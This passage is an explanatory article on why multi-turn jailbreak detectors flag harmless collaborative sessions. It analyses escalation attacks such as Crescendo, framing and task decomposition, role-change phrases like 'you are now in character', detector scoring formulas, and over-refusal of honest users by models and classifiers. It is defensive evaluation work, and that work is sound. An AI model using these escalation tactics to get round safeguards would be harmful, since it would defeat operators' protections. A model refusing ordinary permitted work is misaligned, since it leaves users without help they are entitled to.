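# False positives in multi-turn safety detection: why ordinary collaboration can look like escalation

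## What multi-turn detectors do and what counts as a false positive

A multi-turn detector is a program that scores a conversation between a person and an AI chat system for signs that the person is trying to get forbidden help, such as working instructions for a weapon. A turn is one message from the user or the assistant. Companies that run chat systems add these detectors because the language model, which writes the replies, does not always refuse what its developers trained it to refuse. A detector produces a false positive when it flags a harmless conversation, which can leave an honest user without an answer. The problem is worst for people who work with an assistant over a long session, because they build each request on the last reply, as some attackers do.

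### Why detectors moved from messages to conversations

Early safety filters scored each message alone. This works when someone asks outright for forbidden help, but it works badly against gradual-escalation attacks, which seek that help through a series of small, harmless-looking requests. These attacks are a type of jailbreak, which is any attempt to get a model to break its own safety rules. The best-known is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan first described in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* in April 2024. It opens with a general question, and each later request refers to the model's previous reply and asks for a little more, until the model writes something it would have refused at the start. Russinovich and his colleagues at Microsoft reported high success rates against the main public chat systems of the time, and USENIX Security published their paper in August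 2025.

Microsoft engineers found that their standard filter missed Crescendo because no single prompt posed a threat and keywords were not enough to reveal the harm. Each prompt also followed naturally from the model's previous reply and added only a little. In April 2024, Microsoft announced that it had addressed this by giving the filter the whole prior conversation. This made Crescendo significantly less effective, even with detectors that were otherwise unchanged. Microsoft did not report how much less effective, or how often the longer input led the same detectors to flag harmless conversations.

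Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, measured both false positives and missed attacks. Their detector scores a text by whether it is closer to typical harmful examples or typical harmless ones. They tested it on attacks that disguised words with a substitution cipher and spread the instructions over several turns, and on harmless conversations, about half of which used alarming vocabulary for innocent purposes. When the detector scored only the current user message, it flagged 51.2% of the harmless conversations and missed 6.3% of the attacks. When it scored all of the user's messages so far, those figures fell to 22.0% and 4.2%.

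So context can be evidence of a user's innocence as well as guilt, and scoring whole conversations does not have to produce more false positives. But ciphers are an unusual case, and the result may not apply to attacks in plain, polite language, where a harmless user and an attacker can use the same words. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request that looks ordinary alone can mean something different after earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. The company wants its model to connect the two without overreacting in everyday chats. According to *TRACE* (2026), existing multi-turn defences do this poorly because they largely match conversations against the attacks in their training data, and so cannot reliably tell a sensitive but harmless conversation from one that is escalating.

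### A harmless session and its path through a detector

Suppose an engineer who maintains a company's server sends an assistant five requests: (1) "Write a Python script that reads our server's login log." (2) "Building on that, count failed logins per account." (3) "Remember this for later, and flag the accounts hit most often." (4) "Now extend it to replay those requests against our test server." (5) "Great, rewrite the above as a step-by-step guide for the on-call team."

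The engineer wants to know which accounts are under attack, reproduce the traffic on a company-owned machine, and leave instructions for colleagues. None of this is forbidden, but the session moves in small steps, refers back to earlier answers and ends in a how-to guide, as some attacks do.

Detectors differ in which parts of a conversation they take as input. Qiu and Li used only the user's side. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, scans messages from the user and from software tools at a proxy, a program that inspects every request an application sends to the model. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, also include the assistant's replies. Their detector, built at the security company Zscaler, takes in the most recent 24 turns and at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) from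 each. The login-log session would fit within the turn limit, but the token limit would probably cut much of the code from a reply containing a full script.

The detector then turns the text into a score, usually between 0 and 1. Hu and colleagues' score is an estimated probability that the conversation is an attack. Corll's score adds up points for suspicious phrases and patterns and is capped at 1, so a 0.6 means different things in the two systems. A detector can also produce a new score after every user message. The engineer's session would then get five scores, and one high score could be enough to flag it.

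The system then flags the conversation if its score is at or above a threshold. Hu and colleagues report their main results at a threshold of 0.5, and Corll uses 0.7. Operators choose the threshold, normally by trying several values on conversations they have already labelled.

The last step is to act on the result. Corll's proxy blocks the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a gentler arrangement at the AI company Anthropic. A classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) that needs little computing power screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one, and only the second can cause a refusal. In one version, the first stage passed on about 10% of traffic. Most of those were presumably false alarms, but they used extra computing time without causing refusals. When the team ran its final system on live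 traffic, it flagged 0.05%. That figure includes any real attacks, so the share of harmless traffic flagged should be about that or lower. The checks on OpenAI's GPT-Live voice models can instead steer or interrupt a reply or, in higher-risk cases, end the session. Anthropic also lets users choose whether a flagged message switches them to another model or pauses the conversation.

### Counting the errors

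Corll's test shows how the standard measures work. It used 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations. Nearly all the harmless ones were real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacks | 534 | 54 | 588 |
| Harmless conversations | 121 | 9,945 | 10,066 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, which was 534 of 588 (90.8%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, which was 121 of 10,066 (1.2%). Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are attacks, which was 534 of 655 (81.5%). Precision also depends on the share of attacks in the test set, which was 5.5% here. If that share were smaller, precision would fall even if recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same.

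Corll also reports 98.4% accuracy, the share of all conversations that the detector classified correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would have scored 94.5% on the same data. The 90.8% recall doesn't measure how well the method catches gradual escalation, because Corll assembled most of the attacks from sentences with telltale phrasing. The same method caught none of a separate set of Crescendo-style conversations, which avoid such phrasing.

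All of these numbers are measured at a single threshold. ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises the scores across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold is lowered. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, with a tie counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and random scoring gives 0.5. Hu and colleagues report a ROC-AUC of 0.987. At their threshold of 0.5, the same detector has a recall of 92.1% and a false-positive rate of 2.8%.

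A high ROC-AUC does not guarantee a tolerable false-positive rate. Adding 0.2 to every score leaves the ranking, and therefore the ROC-AUC, unchanged, but a fixed threshold of 0.7 then flags every conversation that used to score 0.5 or more. A change in the input can have a similar effect. Qiu and Li also tested a conventional classifier. They chose its threshold on complete requests written as single messages, and at that threshold it flagged 10.7% of the harmless ones. They then split the same requests over several turns, kept the threshold, and counted a conversation as flagged if the classifier flagged any of its turns. It flagged every conversation, so its recall and its false-positive rate were both 100%.

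For this reason, a careful evaluation reports an operating point as well as the ROC-AUC. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) reports recall at a 10% false-positive rate. It also applies a threshold chosen on artificial conversations to real ones and measures how many are flagged.

### Flags by the detector and refusals by the model

If an engineer gets no answer to message 4, the detector may have flagged the session, or the model may have mistaken replayed logins in the request for a break-in and declined. Both are over-refusals, but only the flag counts toward the detector's false-positive rate. Raising the detector's threshold would not prevent the model's refusal.

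*SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, defines a guardrail as a check added to the model's own safety training, so an attack must get past both to succeed. Honest users' requests must also get past both. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 3.6% of users' chemistry questions, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4% that the model had not refused. In total, about 7% of the questions went unanswered, and a study that recorded only whether users got an answer could not have shown how much of that came from the model and how much from the classifiers.

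Developers who build on Claude can tell whether a classifier cut off a reply or the model refused. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that a classifier leaves a marker in the response, with the category of policy involved, whereas the model's refusal arrives as ordinary text. Someone who counts only the markers will therefore miss every refusal the model wrote.

A false positive can lead to a weaker answer instead of a refusal. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, it expected its biology classifiers to flag many legitimate questions and sent those questions to a less capable model. The company accepted this because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. A survey of refusals might miss these false positives.

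### What counts as an attack

The false-positive rate also depends on which conversations the testers call harmless, and testers differ on this. Hu and colleagues point out that some datasets label a conversation as an attack if the user made a malicious attempt, while others do so only if the attempt succeeded and the assistant produced forbidden content. Their own training data follows the second rule. If a user spends ten turns trying to extract something dangerous and the assistant never provides it, a detector that flags the conversation is right under the first rule but has produced a false positive under the second.

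In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) report results that show how much the number of false positives depends on what counts as an attack, though they tested single messages, not conversations. They took 100 harmful requests, surrounded each with text meant to get it past a model's safety training, and sent them to Llama-3.1-8B. An automated judge scored 27 as successes and 73 as failures. A filter that scored the same prompts in advance, with its threshold set to flag about 5% of harmless prompts, flagged 31 of the failures (42.5%) and 4 of the successes (14.8%). If every attempt counts as an attack, the filter caught 35 of 100 attacks with no false positives. If only successes count, it caught 4 of 27, and 31 of its 35 flags were false positives.

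Luo and colleagues conclude that such a filter mostly flags attacks that would have failed anyway. That is a fair criticism if the aim is to prevent harm. The attempt rule seems better for judging how a detector affects honest users, because the 31 people behind those "errors" were not honest users. The success rule also makes the label depend on the model, so the same conversation can be an attack on a weak model and harmless on a stronger one. In one dataset that Qiu and Li used, the same question can have different labels depending on the answer paired with it. The login-log session is harmless under both rules, since the engineer has no malicious aim and the replies don't need to contain anything forbidden.

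A dataset's "negative" class can also contain real attacks if the label means only that one kind of risk is absent. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tests for risk that builds up across turns, and one of its data sources labels many blunt, single-message attacks "negative" because nothing in them builds up. The paper warns against reading the flag rate on that class as a false-positive rate. It instead measures false positives on about 1,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, filtered to remove known unsafe keywords. The rates ranged from zero to 20%, depending on the detector and the data used to set its threshold.

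## Features that ordinary collaboration shares with escalation

The login-log session looks like an attack because attackers and honest users do many of the same things. How much each behavior should count against a user depends on how often it occurs in attacks compared with ordinary work.

### Eight attack strategies

Hu and colleagues sorted the 48,339 attacks in their training data into eight strategies:

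| Strategy | What the attacker does | Conversations |
|---|---|---:|
| Framing and disguise | Wraps a harmful request in a respectable role, an academic purpose or a fiction | 24,392 |
| Escalating manipulation | Starts with a harmful request and makes each new one slightly more specific or harmful | 9,839 |
| Gradual escalation | Starts on a harmless topic and steers toward a harmful request over 6 to 34 turns | 4,986 |
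| Refusal persistence | Rephrases a request after a refusal until the model complies | 4,657 |
| Task decomposition | Splits a harmful goal into questions that each look innocent | 2,095 |
| Prompt injection and others | Tells the model to ignore its instructions, among other tactics | 1,214 |
| Sudden adversarial insertion | Puts one harmful message late in a harmless conversation | 903 |
| Context narrowing | Ends a harmless discussion by asking for it in a harmful new form | 253 |

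The counts come from one training set, so they don't show which strategies attackers favour in practice. The gradual escalation category is also narrow, since escalating manipulation and task decomposition are other ways to get forbidden help through small requests.

Hu and colleagues also trained on hard negatives, which are harmless conversations chosen or written to resemble attacks. Their examples grow more complex, contain polite follow-ups or run for a long time. They added similar conversations to their test set, arguing that real harmless ones rarely resemble jailbreaks in structure.

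Patterns across turns are probably uncommon in chat logs as a whole. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 60% of WildChat conversations consist of one message and one reply, which is too short for any such pattern. These patterns seem more common when people do sustained work. When Jin and colleagues recruited 1,058 people to do tasks of their own choosing with an assistant, the median conversation had eight turns, and most of the users' messages extended what had come before.

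### Building on the last reply

People also build on each other's words when they talk among themselves. The psychologist Herbert Clark described conversation as joint work in which speakers build up common ground, which is what each takes the other to have understood. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) applied his ideas to chat logs in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*. They treat a follow-up such as "Can you make it longer?" as a sign that the user has understood the last reply and wants to go on from there.

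This naturally leads people to refer to earlier output. The engineer writes "Building on that" in message 2 because pasting the script back in would waste time, and the next three messages refer back with "this", "it" and "the above". Crescendo attackers also refer to earlier output, and in escalating manipulation the attacker exploits compliance from earlier turns.

Users often refer to earlier replies in ordinary conversations. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) examined 350 real conversations of five to ten exchanges. Of the users' later messages, 30.5% gave concrete feedback on an earlier reply ("Use Python instead of Java for the code example"), and another 33.1% referred back without giving such feedback. The remaining 36.4% were new requests that made sense alone. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) reports that users built on previous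 exchanges in 85.7% of 9,830 multi-turn conversations. Both studies used a language model for classification, so the figures are approximate. Still, a detector that treated references to earlier output as suspicious would find them in most long conversations.

Small steps are nearly as common. In Jin and colleagues' data, 57.0% of user messages extended or deepened the previous task, or about three quarters if opening messages are excluded. The participants were paid and had ten minutes per task, so the figure may not hold exactly in other settings. Follow-ups also vary by type of task. *MonitrLLM* (2026) reports that 80.0% of coding conversations had at least one, against 30.8% of brainstorming conversations.

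Programmers work this way because they can check each piece before adding the next. The engineer's first four messages follow this pattern. Task decomposition looks the same, except that the pieces add up to something harmful. *TRACE* describes a model that lists signs of manipulation before it replies. The model's instructions explicitly exclude ordinary step-by-step questioning from the sign called task-splitting.

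Requests also become more specific as honest work goes on, partly because assistants rarely ask what the user wants. Shaikh and colleagues found that language models asked for clarification in about 2% of their turns. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of about 3% for coding agents, which edit files and run commands themselves. Users therefore supply the missing detail after seeing an answer that doesn't quite fit, and an honest session goes from broad to narrow, as gradual escalation does. The engineer starts with a whole log, moves to the accounts hit most often and ends up with traffic for one server.

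Polite follow-ups often come with requests for a new format. The title of the Crescendo paper, *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, contains praise, a reference to the last reply and a request for a new format. So does the engineer's message 5: "Great, rewrite the above as a step-by-step guide for the on-call team." That message is even closer to context narrowing, which Hu and colleagues illustrate with "rewrite the above as a step-by-step guide to...". The two cases can't be told apart by their wording, because they differ in what "the above" contains and what the guide would help someone do.

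In honest work, "great" usually means that the last step succeeded, and a new format makes the same material useful to other readers. Anthropic found that users were 14.5 percentage points more likely to specify a format in conversations that produced code, documents or similar outputs. Hu and colleagues' test set includes 390 short, harmless conversations with polite follow-ups, because detectors can mistake thanks for what attackers write after a refusal. *TRACE* includes rapport-building as a sign, but routine acknowledgements between turns don't count toward it.

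### Asking again, giving a reason and running long

Attackers often respond to a refusal by trying the same request from another angle, a tactic called refusal persistence. Honest users also repeat themselves when the assistant gets something wrong. In the WildChat and Microsoft Bing Chat logs that Shaikh and colleagues studied, 18% of user turns corrected a misunderstanding and 5% rephrased the same request. In a comparison set where a human played the assistant, the figures were 3% and 4%. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the assistant's mistakes cause many of the corrections.

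Programmers correct their assistants much more often. Baumann and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their work with coding agents. In the sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Most sessions still went well.

A detector could treat a repeated request after an error differently from one after a refusal. This would help, but models also refuse harmless requests. The engineer repeats nothing in the five messages, but suppose the assistant had declined message 4 as a possible break-in. The engineer would probably have explained that the company owns the test server and asked again. The mistaken refusal would have added two more features of an attack to the session, a repeated request and a stated justification.

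Stating a role or purpose is the main feature of framing and disguise, which accounts for half of Hu and colleagues' attacks, but helpful users do it too. The engineer mentions "our server", "our test server" and the on-call team, and each detail helps the assistant write something suitable. The assistant often can't work out this kind of context alone. Jin and colleagues asked participants to record their unspoken reasons for each message, and found that even advanced models had difficulty inferring those reasons from the conversation. A detector that penalises explanations therefore penalises users for giving the model information it needs.

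*TRACE* tries to separate the two uses. A claim of authority counts as manipulation only if the user uses it to get around the model's safeguards, and an academic purpose counts only if it is what makes a worrying request look acceptable. Mentioning the on-call team would easily pass under a rule like this. The claim to own the test server is harder to judge, because replaying logins against a stranger's machine could be an attack. That claim is part of what makes message 4 acceptable, and the assistant can't check it.

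Length is a feature of gradual escalation, which needs time to move from a harmless topic to a harmful one. Counting the assistant's replies, the engineer's session has ten turns, well within the range in Hu and colleagues' training data. But a long conversation is often a sign that the assistant is failing. In *MonitrLLM*, conversations that participants rated as failures averaged 6.11 user messages, against 3.12 for successes. If a detector is more likely to flag a conversation as it gets longer, many of the people it flags will already have had a bad session. Hu and colleagues included 278 harmless conversations of more than 20 turns in their test set to check that their detector was not simply responding to length.

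### How much one feature should count

The standard way to weigh a feature is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the feature appears in attacks than in harmless conversations:

likelihood ratio = share of attacks with the feature ÷ share of harmless conversations with the feature

Suppose that one session in 100 is an attack, and that the phrase "building on that" appears in 60% of attacks and 50% of harmless sessions. (These numbers are invented.) The phrase is then 0.60 ÷ 0.50 = 1.2 times as common in attacks as in harmless sessions, so seeing it multiplies the odds of an attack by 1.2. The odds rise from 1:99 to 1.2:99, and the probability rises from 1% to about 1.2%.

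A phrase can therefore occur in most attacks and still be almost useless for detecting them. A rarer phrase may be far more useful. If it occurred in 6% of attacks and 0.1% of harmless sessions, its ratio would be 60, and finding it would raise the probability of an attack from 1% to about 38%. Whether a ratio of 60 justifies a flag depends on how rare attacks are and how harmful a mistake would be.

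Developers who study only attacks can estimate the numerator of the ratio but not the denominator. Studies of ordinary logs help estimate the denominator and show that it varies widely between groups of users. Jin and colleagues classified 2.9% of user messages as retries or revisions of an earlier task, while Baumann and colleagues found pushback after 46% of prompts. Different definitions may explain part of this gap, but it is still large enough to matter.

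If attackers push back in 50% of their messages, the ratio is about 17 using Jin and colleagues' figure for harmless users, which is strong evidence of an attack, but only about 1.1 using Baumann and colleagues' figure. A company that tuned its detector on everyday chat could therefore mistake a programmer's bug reports for signs of an attack, even though its estimate was correct for the conversations it had used.

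### When several features are one piece of evidence

The engineer's session contains many shared features, but together they may be weaker evidence than their number suggests. If five phrases each have a ratio of 1.2 and occur independently of one another, both among attacks and among harmless sessions, their combined ratio is 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. For ten phrases it is about 6.2. But the phrases usually aren't independent, because someone who works in small steps will tend to use all of them, so multiplying their ratios isn't valid.

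A simple invented model shows how much this matters. Suppose every user either works step by step, using each of five phrases with probability 90%, or asks for everything at once, using each with probability 10%. Half of harmless sessions and 62.5% of attacks are step by step, so each phrase appears in 50% of harmless sessions and 60% of attacks, as before.

| What the detector finds | Harmless sessions | Attacks | Likelihood ratio |
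|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One particular phrase | 50% | 60% | 1.20 |
| All five, if they were independent | 3.1% | 7.8% | 2.49 |
| All five, given the two working styles | 29.5% | 36.9% | 1.25 |

Seeing all five phrases is barely stronger evidence of an attack than seeing one. They all show that the user works step by step, and this style is only 1.25 times as common among attackers as among harmless users (62.5% against 50%), so more phrases of the same kind can't push the ratio past 1.25. The dependence between the phrases affects false positives more than it affects the ratio. A developer who assumed independence and flagged only sessions with all five phrases would expect to flag 3.1% of harmless sessions but would actually flag 29.5%.

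Real conversations show this kind of clustering. Anthropic tracked 11 behaviours it considers signs of skilled use, such as clarifying a goal or questioning the model's reasoning. When users built on earlier exchanges, their conversations contained an average of 2.67 of the other behaviours, compared with 1.33 when they didn't. These behaviours differ from the features that attack detectors look for, and they may occur together because longer conversations leave room for more of them. Length would then be another common cause, and the signs would still not be independent. Anthropic also advises users to treat a first answer as a starting point, ask follow-up questions and push back, so people who follow this advice will show more of the features at once.

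Repeated requests also cluster. Shaikh and colleagues found that a user turn in WildChat had a 12% chance of addressing a misunderstanding to begin with, but a 30% chance if the previous user turn had done so. In Bing Chat, the chance rose from 8% to 32%. One unresolved misunderstanding can produce three corrections in a row, so they are much weaker evidence of persistence than three unrelated corrections would be.

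Some detectors nevertheless give higher scores for variety. Corll's formula raises the score when phrases from several categories appear, on the reasoning that this suggests deliberate probing. That reasoning would be sound if honest users rarely combined the categories. A developer can check whether they do by measuring how often the whole combination occurs in harmless sessions, rather than multiplying the rates for each category.

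*TRACE*, by contrast, instructs the model to pick the most specific sign when several overlap, and not to base its risk score on how many it finds. In attacks, the share of turns with at least one sign rose from 4% at the first turn to 85% by the seventh, while in harmless multi-turn conversations it stayed near zero. This is good evidence that a detector can ignore ordinary follow-ups if its signs depend on where the conversation is heading. The evidence is weaker for sessions like the engineer's, because *TRACE* tested sensitive but harmless requests as single prompts, which are too short to show a working style.

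## Phrase lists and running risk scores

The simplest multi-turn detectors search each message for suspicious phrases and combine the matches into one score for the conversation. They don't analyze what the conversation is about, so whether they flag an honest user depends on which phrases are on the list and how they add up the matches.

### Why operators use phrase lists

Website firewalls used this approach before chat systems did. The Core Rule Set (CRS) is a collection of rules for such firewalls. According to CRS's *Anomaly Scoring*, each rule that matches a web request adds 2 to 5 points to a running total, and the firewall blocks the request if the total reaches a threshold, normally 5. The firewall usually also logs which rule matched and on what text, so an operator can see what caused a false positive.

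Speed is a large part of the appeal of phrase lists. A proxy has to decide on each request before the model receives it. Corll estimates that asking a language model to decide would add 100 to 500 milliseconds, while matching phrases takes microseconds. Yohann, who developed a proxy called Senthex, estimates 200 to 500 milliseconds in *How I Detect Multi-Turn Prompt Injections Without ML*, compared with 16 for all of Senthex's checks together. Small models can be faster. Corll's follow-up paper, *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026), reports a median of 49 milliseconds for Prompt Guard 2, a detector from Meta with 22 million parameters. But the slowest 5% of requests took 324 milliseconds or more, and a list of 75 hand-written patterns took less than one millisecond.

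Phrase lists are also cheap. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* lists word filters as free, while filters that classify content cost about €0.26 per 1,000 text units of up to 1,000 characters each. At that price, a service that handles a million 6,000-character requests a day would pay about €1,550 daily.

The third reason is security. A language model used as a detector has to process the attacker's text, and text that manipulates the main model may manipulate the detector too. A phrase list doesn't follow instructions, so an attacker can only evade it by avoiding the listed phrases. This argument is weaker against small classifiers that output only a label, although attackers can still search for wording that fools them.

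### From an average to a running total

Once each message has a score, the detector needs a way to combine the scores. An obvious choice is a weighted average that gives later messages more weight. In the version that Corll examined, the weights rise evenly from 1 for the first message to 2 for the last:

average = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here s is a message's score and w is its weight. If every message has the same score s, the weights cancel and the average is s, however long the conversation is. An average can never exceed the highest score in it, so if someone tries a trick that scores 0.5 in every message, a threshold of 0.7 will never catch them. Five of Corll's nine handwritten attacks scored between 0.3 and 0.5 in this way, even though every user message matched a pattern.

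Corll looked for a replacement in fields that accumulate evidence over time. One model was CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for quality control. At each step, CUSUM subtracts the value that would be normal from the new measurement and adds the difference to a running total, which can't fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + measurement − normal value)

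Suppose a machine is meant to make parts 10 mm wide. One part of 10.1 mm means little, because parts vary. Twenty such parts in a row bring the total excess to 2 mm, which is good evidence that something has changed.

Corll kept the idea that repeated weak signals should count for more than a single one. But the resulting formula doesn't subtract a normal value, which matters for honest users who often use phrases on the list.

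### The peak-plus-accumulation formula

Corll's program first checks each message against four categories of phrases:

| Category | What the phrases do | Weight |
|---|---|---:|
| Role confusion | Tell the model that it is now in another role or mode | 0.5 |
| Instruction seeding | Plant something for later use ("remember this for later") | 0.4 |
| Deferred authority | Claim that someone has given permission | 0.3 |
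| Escalation probing | Ask whether the model could get around a rule | 0.3 |

A message's score is the sum of the weights of the categories it matches, capped at 1. Each category counts only once, even if several of its phrases match. This avoids a quirk of CRS, where more than 50 rules cover one common type of attack, so a single attempt can easily score 15 or 20 points.

The program then combines the message scores:

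score = highest message score
 + 0.45 × share of messages that match
 + 0.15 × (number of categories matched − 1)
 + 0.2 if the latest three or more scores rise at every step
 + 0.7 if the user keeps sending similar messages

The category term is zero if nothing matches. The program caps the total at 1 and blocks the request if the total is 0.7 or more. Scoring starts once the conversation contains two user messages.

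Someone who uses a role-confusion phrase in all four of their messages now scores 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95 and gets blocked. The formula also makes it possible to calculate how many matches a harmless conversation can contain before the program blocks it, leaving aside the last two bonuses:

| What matches | When the program blocks |
|---|---|
| Role confusion only | At least 4 in 9 messages match |
| Instruction seeding only | At least 2 in 3 messages match |
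| Deferred authority only, or escalation probing only | At least 8 in 9 messages match |
| Role confusion once and another category once, in different messages | The conversation has 18 messages or fewer |
| Any two categories in the same message | Always |

Because the formula uses the share of matching messages, it does not accumulate evidence as CUSUM does. Four matches in four messages and forty in forty both give 0.95. Short conversations are easier to block than long ones. If the opening message "you are now in character as a ship's captain" matches role confusion, a user who then sends one ordinary message scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.725, which is enough to block the conversation at the second message. Corll's WildChat sample contained only conversations with at least three user messages, so it had no complete sessions this short.

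### Scoring the login-log session

With the default categories, only the engineer's message 3 matches, because it contains "Remember this for later". The score is 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.49, and the session passes.

Suppose the operator worries about Crescendo and adds a category of continuation phrases with a weight of 0.3. (Corll's list has no such category.) The new category matches "Building on that" in message 2, "Now extend it" in message 4 and "rewrite the above" in message 5. Four of the five messages now match, in two categories, so the score is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.91, and the program blocks the session. If the engineer leaves out "Remember this for later", which doesn't change the request, the score is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.57, and the session passes.

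A live proxy doesn't wait for message 5, so the scores along the way matter too:

| After message | Default categories | With continuation phrases | With continuation phrases, but without "Remember this for later" |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.57 |

In the middle column, the proxy would stop the engineer's session at message 3. The first three messages score 0, 0.3 and 0.4, and the formula adds 0.2 because the scores rise at every step. The scores for messages 4 and 5 are those they would have received if the session had continued.

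Continuation phrases would rarely block a session by themselves. A category with a weight of 0.3 has to match in at least eight of nine messages to do that, and an opening message can't match because it has nothing to refer back to. But a session in which 60% of messages match scores 0.57, and one match from any other category adds at least 0.15, which takes it past the threshold. Huang and colleagues found that about 64% of users' later messages refer to earlier ones, which suggests that the new category would put many long sessions near this level, where a single match from any other category would block them.

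### Resending a long prompt

The program adds its largest bonus, 0.7, for repetition. It compares each user message with the previous message by dividing the number of three-word sequences they share by the number of distinct three-word sequences in both together. The bonus applies if the result is above 0.5 for three consecutive pairs of messages, which takes at least four messages. The program ignores messages shorter than 20 tokens, so typing "try again" four times has no effect.

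A developer testing a 200-word prompt might change one word in the middle each time. If no three-word run occurs twice, the prompt contains 198 such runs, and each change affects three of them. Two successive versions therefore share 195 of the 201 distinct runs found across both, a similarity of 0.97. The similarity would stay above 0.5 even if the developer replaced a continuous passage of 63 words each time.

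On the fourth version, the program adds 0.7 to the score. Corll describes this bonus as "near-threshold alone", but the formula blocks scores of exactly 0.7, so repetition leads to a block even if nothing else matches. A bonus of 0.65 would fit the description better and would require at least one match from the phrase list.

Corll set the bonus high because earlier research had found that multi-turn jailbreaks work much like repeated attempts at a single attack. That finding is evidence that attackers repeat themselves, but a high bonus makes sense only if honest users rarely do. People resend long prompts to compare wordings, to apply the same instructions to new data, or to try again after a mistaken refusal. Corll doesn't list repetition among the causes of false positives, so it may be uncommon in everyday ChatGPT use, but this is weak evidence about developers who test prompts for a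 living.

Yohann's proxy lowers its threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 after three suspicious requests, and to 0.3 if the user rewords them. After five blocked requests, it refuses everything for 15 minutes. This makes it harder for attackers to find the threshold by trial and error. But honest users naturally reword a request after a false positive, which makes another false positive more likely.

### Results on real and assembled conversations

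All 121 of the formula's false positives came from the 10,000 WildChat conversations in the test. Corll traced them to roleplay ("you are now in character as..."), discussions of what AI systems can do ("switch to a different mode") and stories with authority figures. Roleplay is an unsurprising cause because role confusion has the highest weight in the formula, and people running a long roleplay may set the scene many times.

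The test also included 60 harmless conversations with one suspicious sentence each, and the program blocked none of them. Corll takes this to confirm that isolated phrases don't cause blocks. But the scoring formula made that result almost certain, because these conversations had at least three messages, so a single match in one category could score no more than 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65.

The 90.8% recall comes from attacks that suited the formula. Corll extracted 5,529 sentences from a public collection of adversarial prompts, sorted them into the formula's four categories, and assembled them into 579 conversations. The other nine attacks were handwritten. Of the 54 attacks that the program missed, 39 used only one of the two categories with a weight of 0.3 and didn't match in enough messages. The other 15 opened with harmless messages, which lowered the share of messages that matched.

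Corll reports tuning the settings on separate conversations, but the tuning chart and the final results both list 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations. If the two sets overlap, the published figures probably overstate performance slightly.

The formula missed all of the Crescendo-style attacks, which came from a collection called SafeMTData. It also had 0% recall on a set of social-engineering attempts published by Anthropic, and the weighted average did no better on either set. Corll left both sets out of the headline figures because they test a different ability.

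That is a reasonable choice for a paper about how to combine matches, and Corll states it openly. It matters more to someone choosing a product, because Corll built the formula into an open-source proxy called Parapet. Parapet's *Open-source LLM security* advertises protection against multi-turn attacks and quotes the 90.8% and 1.2%, but not the 0%. On this evidence, an operator who installed the detector to stop Crescendo would get the false positives without any protection against Crescendo.

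### Are the patterns or the formula to blame?

Corll attributes the 121 false positives to "pattern specificity issues, not scoring issues". On this view, better patterns would remove them without changing the formula.

The phrase "switch to a different mode" is too broad to be much evidence of anyone's intentions. Yohann's proxy searches the assistant's replies for signs that a jailbreak has already worked, and adds 0.2 to the score if it finds one. One of the phrases it looks for, "sure, i can help with that", is even broader. An assistant might write it in reply to almost anything, so no scoring rule can make up for including it.

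Corll's tuning results also partly support the reply. When the persistence factor (the 0.45 in the formula) was only 0.375, the false-positive rate was still 1.11%, or about 112 conversations, so most of the false positives don't depend on the factor's exact value. Raising it to 0.6 with the same patterns brought the rate to 1.51%, or about 152 conversations, so the scoring alone caused the 40 extra false positives.

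Narrower patterns can miss most attacks. In Corll's follow-up paper, the 75 hand-written patterns had a precision of 99.2% on single messages but caught only 14.1% of the attacks. Corll then added a classifier that learns from fragments of words. It caught 96.0% of the attacks, but it also flagged 51.9% of 2,386 harmless documents about security, many of which quoted or discussed attacks. With a much stricter threshold, it still flagged 12.3% of them. Patterns can't easily separate someone who uses a phrase from someone who mentions it, and an engineer investigating a break-in will often need to mention it.

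The choice of scoring rule matters most when honest users match a pattern often. The next table shows four rules applied to the same message scores. With continuation phrases included, the engineer's five messages score 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The attacker uses a role-confusion phrase in all five messages, and each scores 0.5. Yohann's rule multiplies the running total by 0.9 before adding each new score. The CUSUM example assumes that a programmer's message normally scores 0.3.

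| Scoring rule | Engineer | Attacker |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weighted average | 0.28 | 0.50 |
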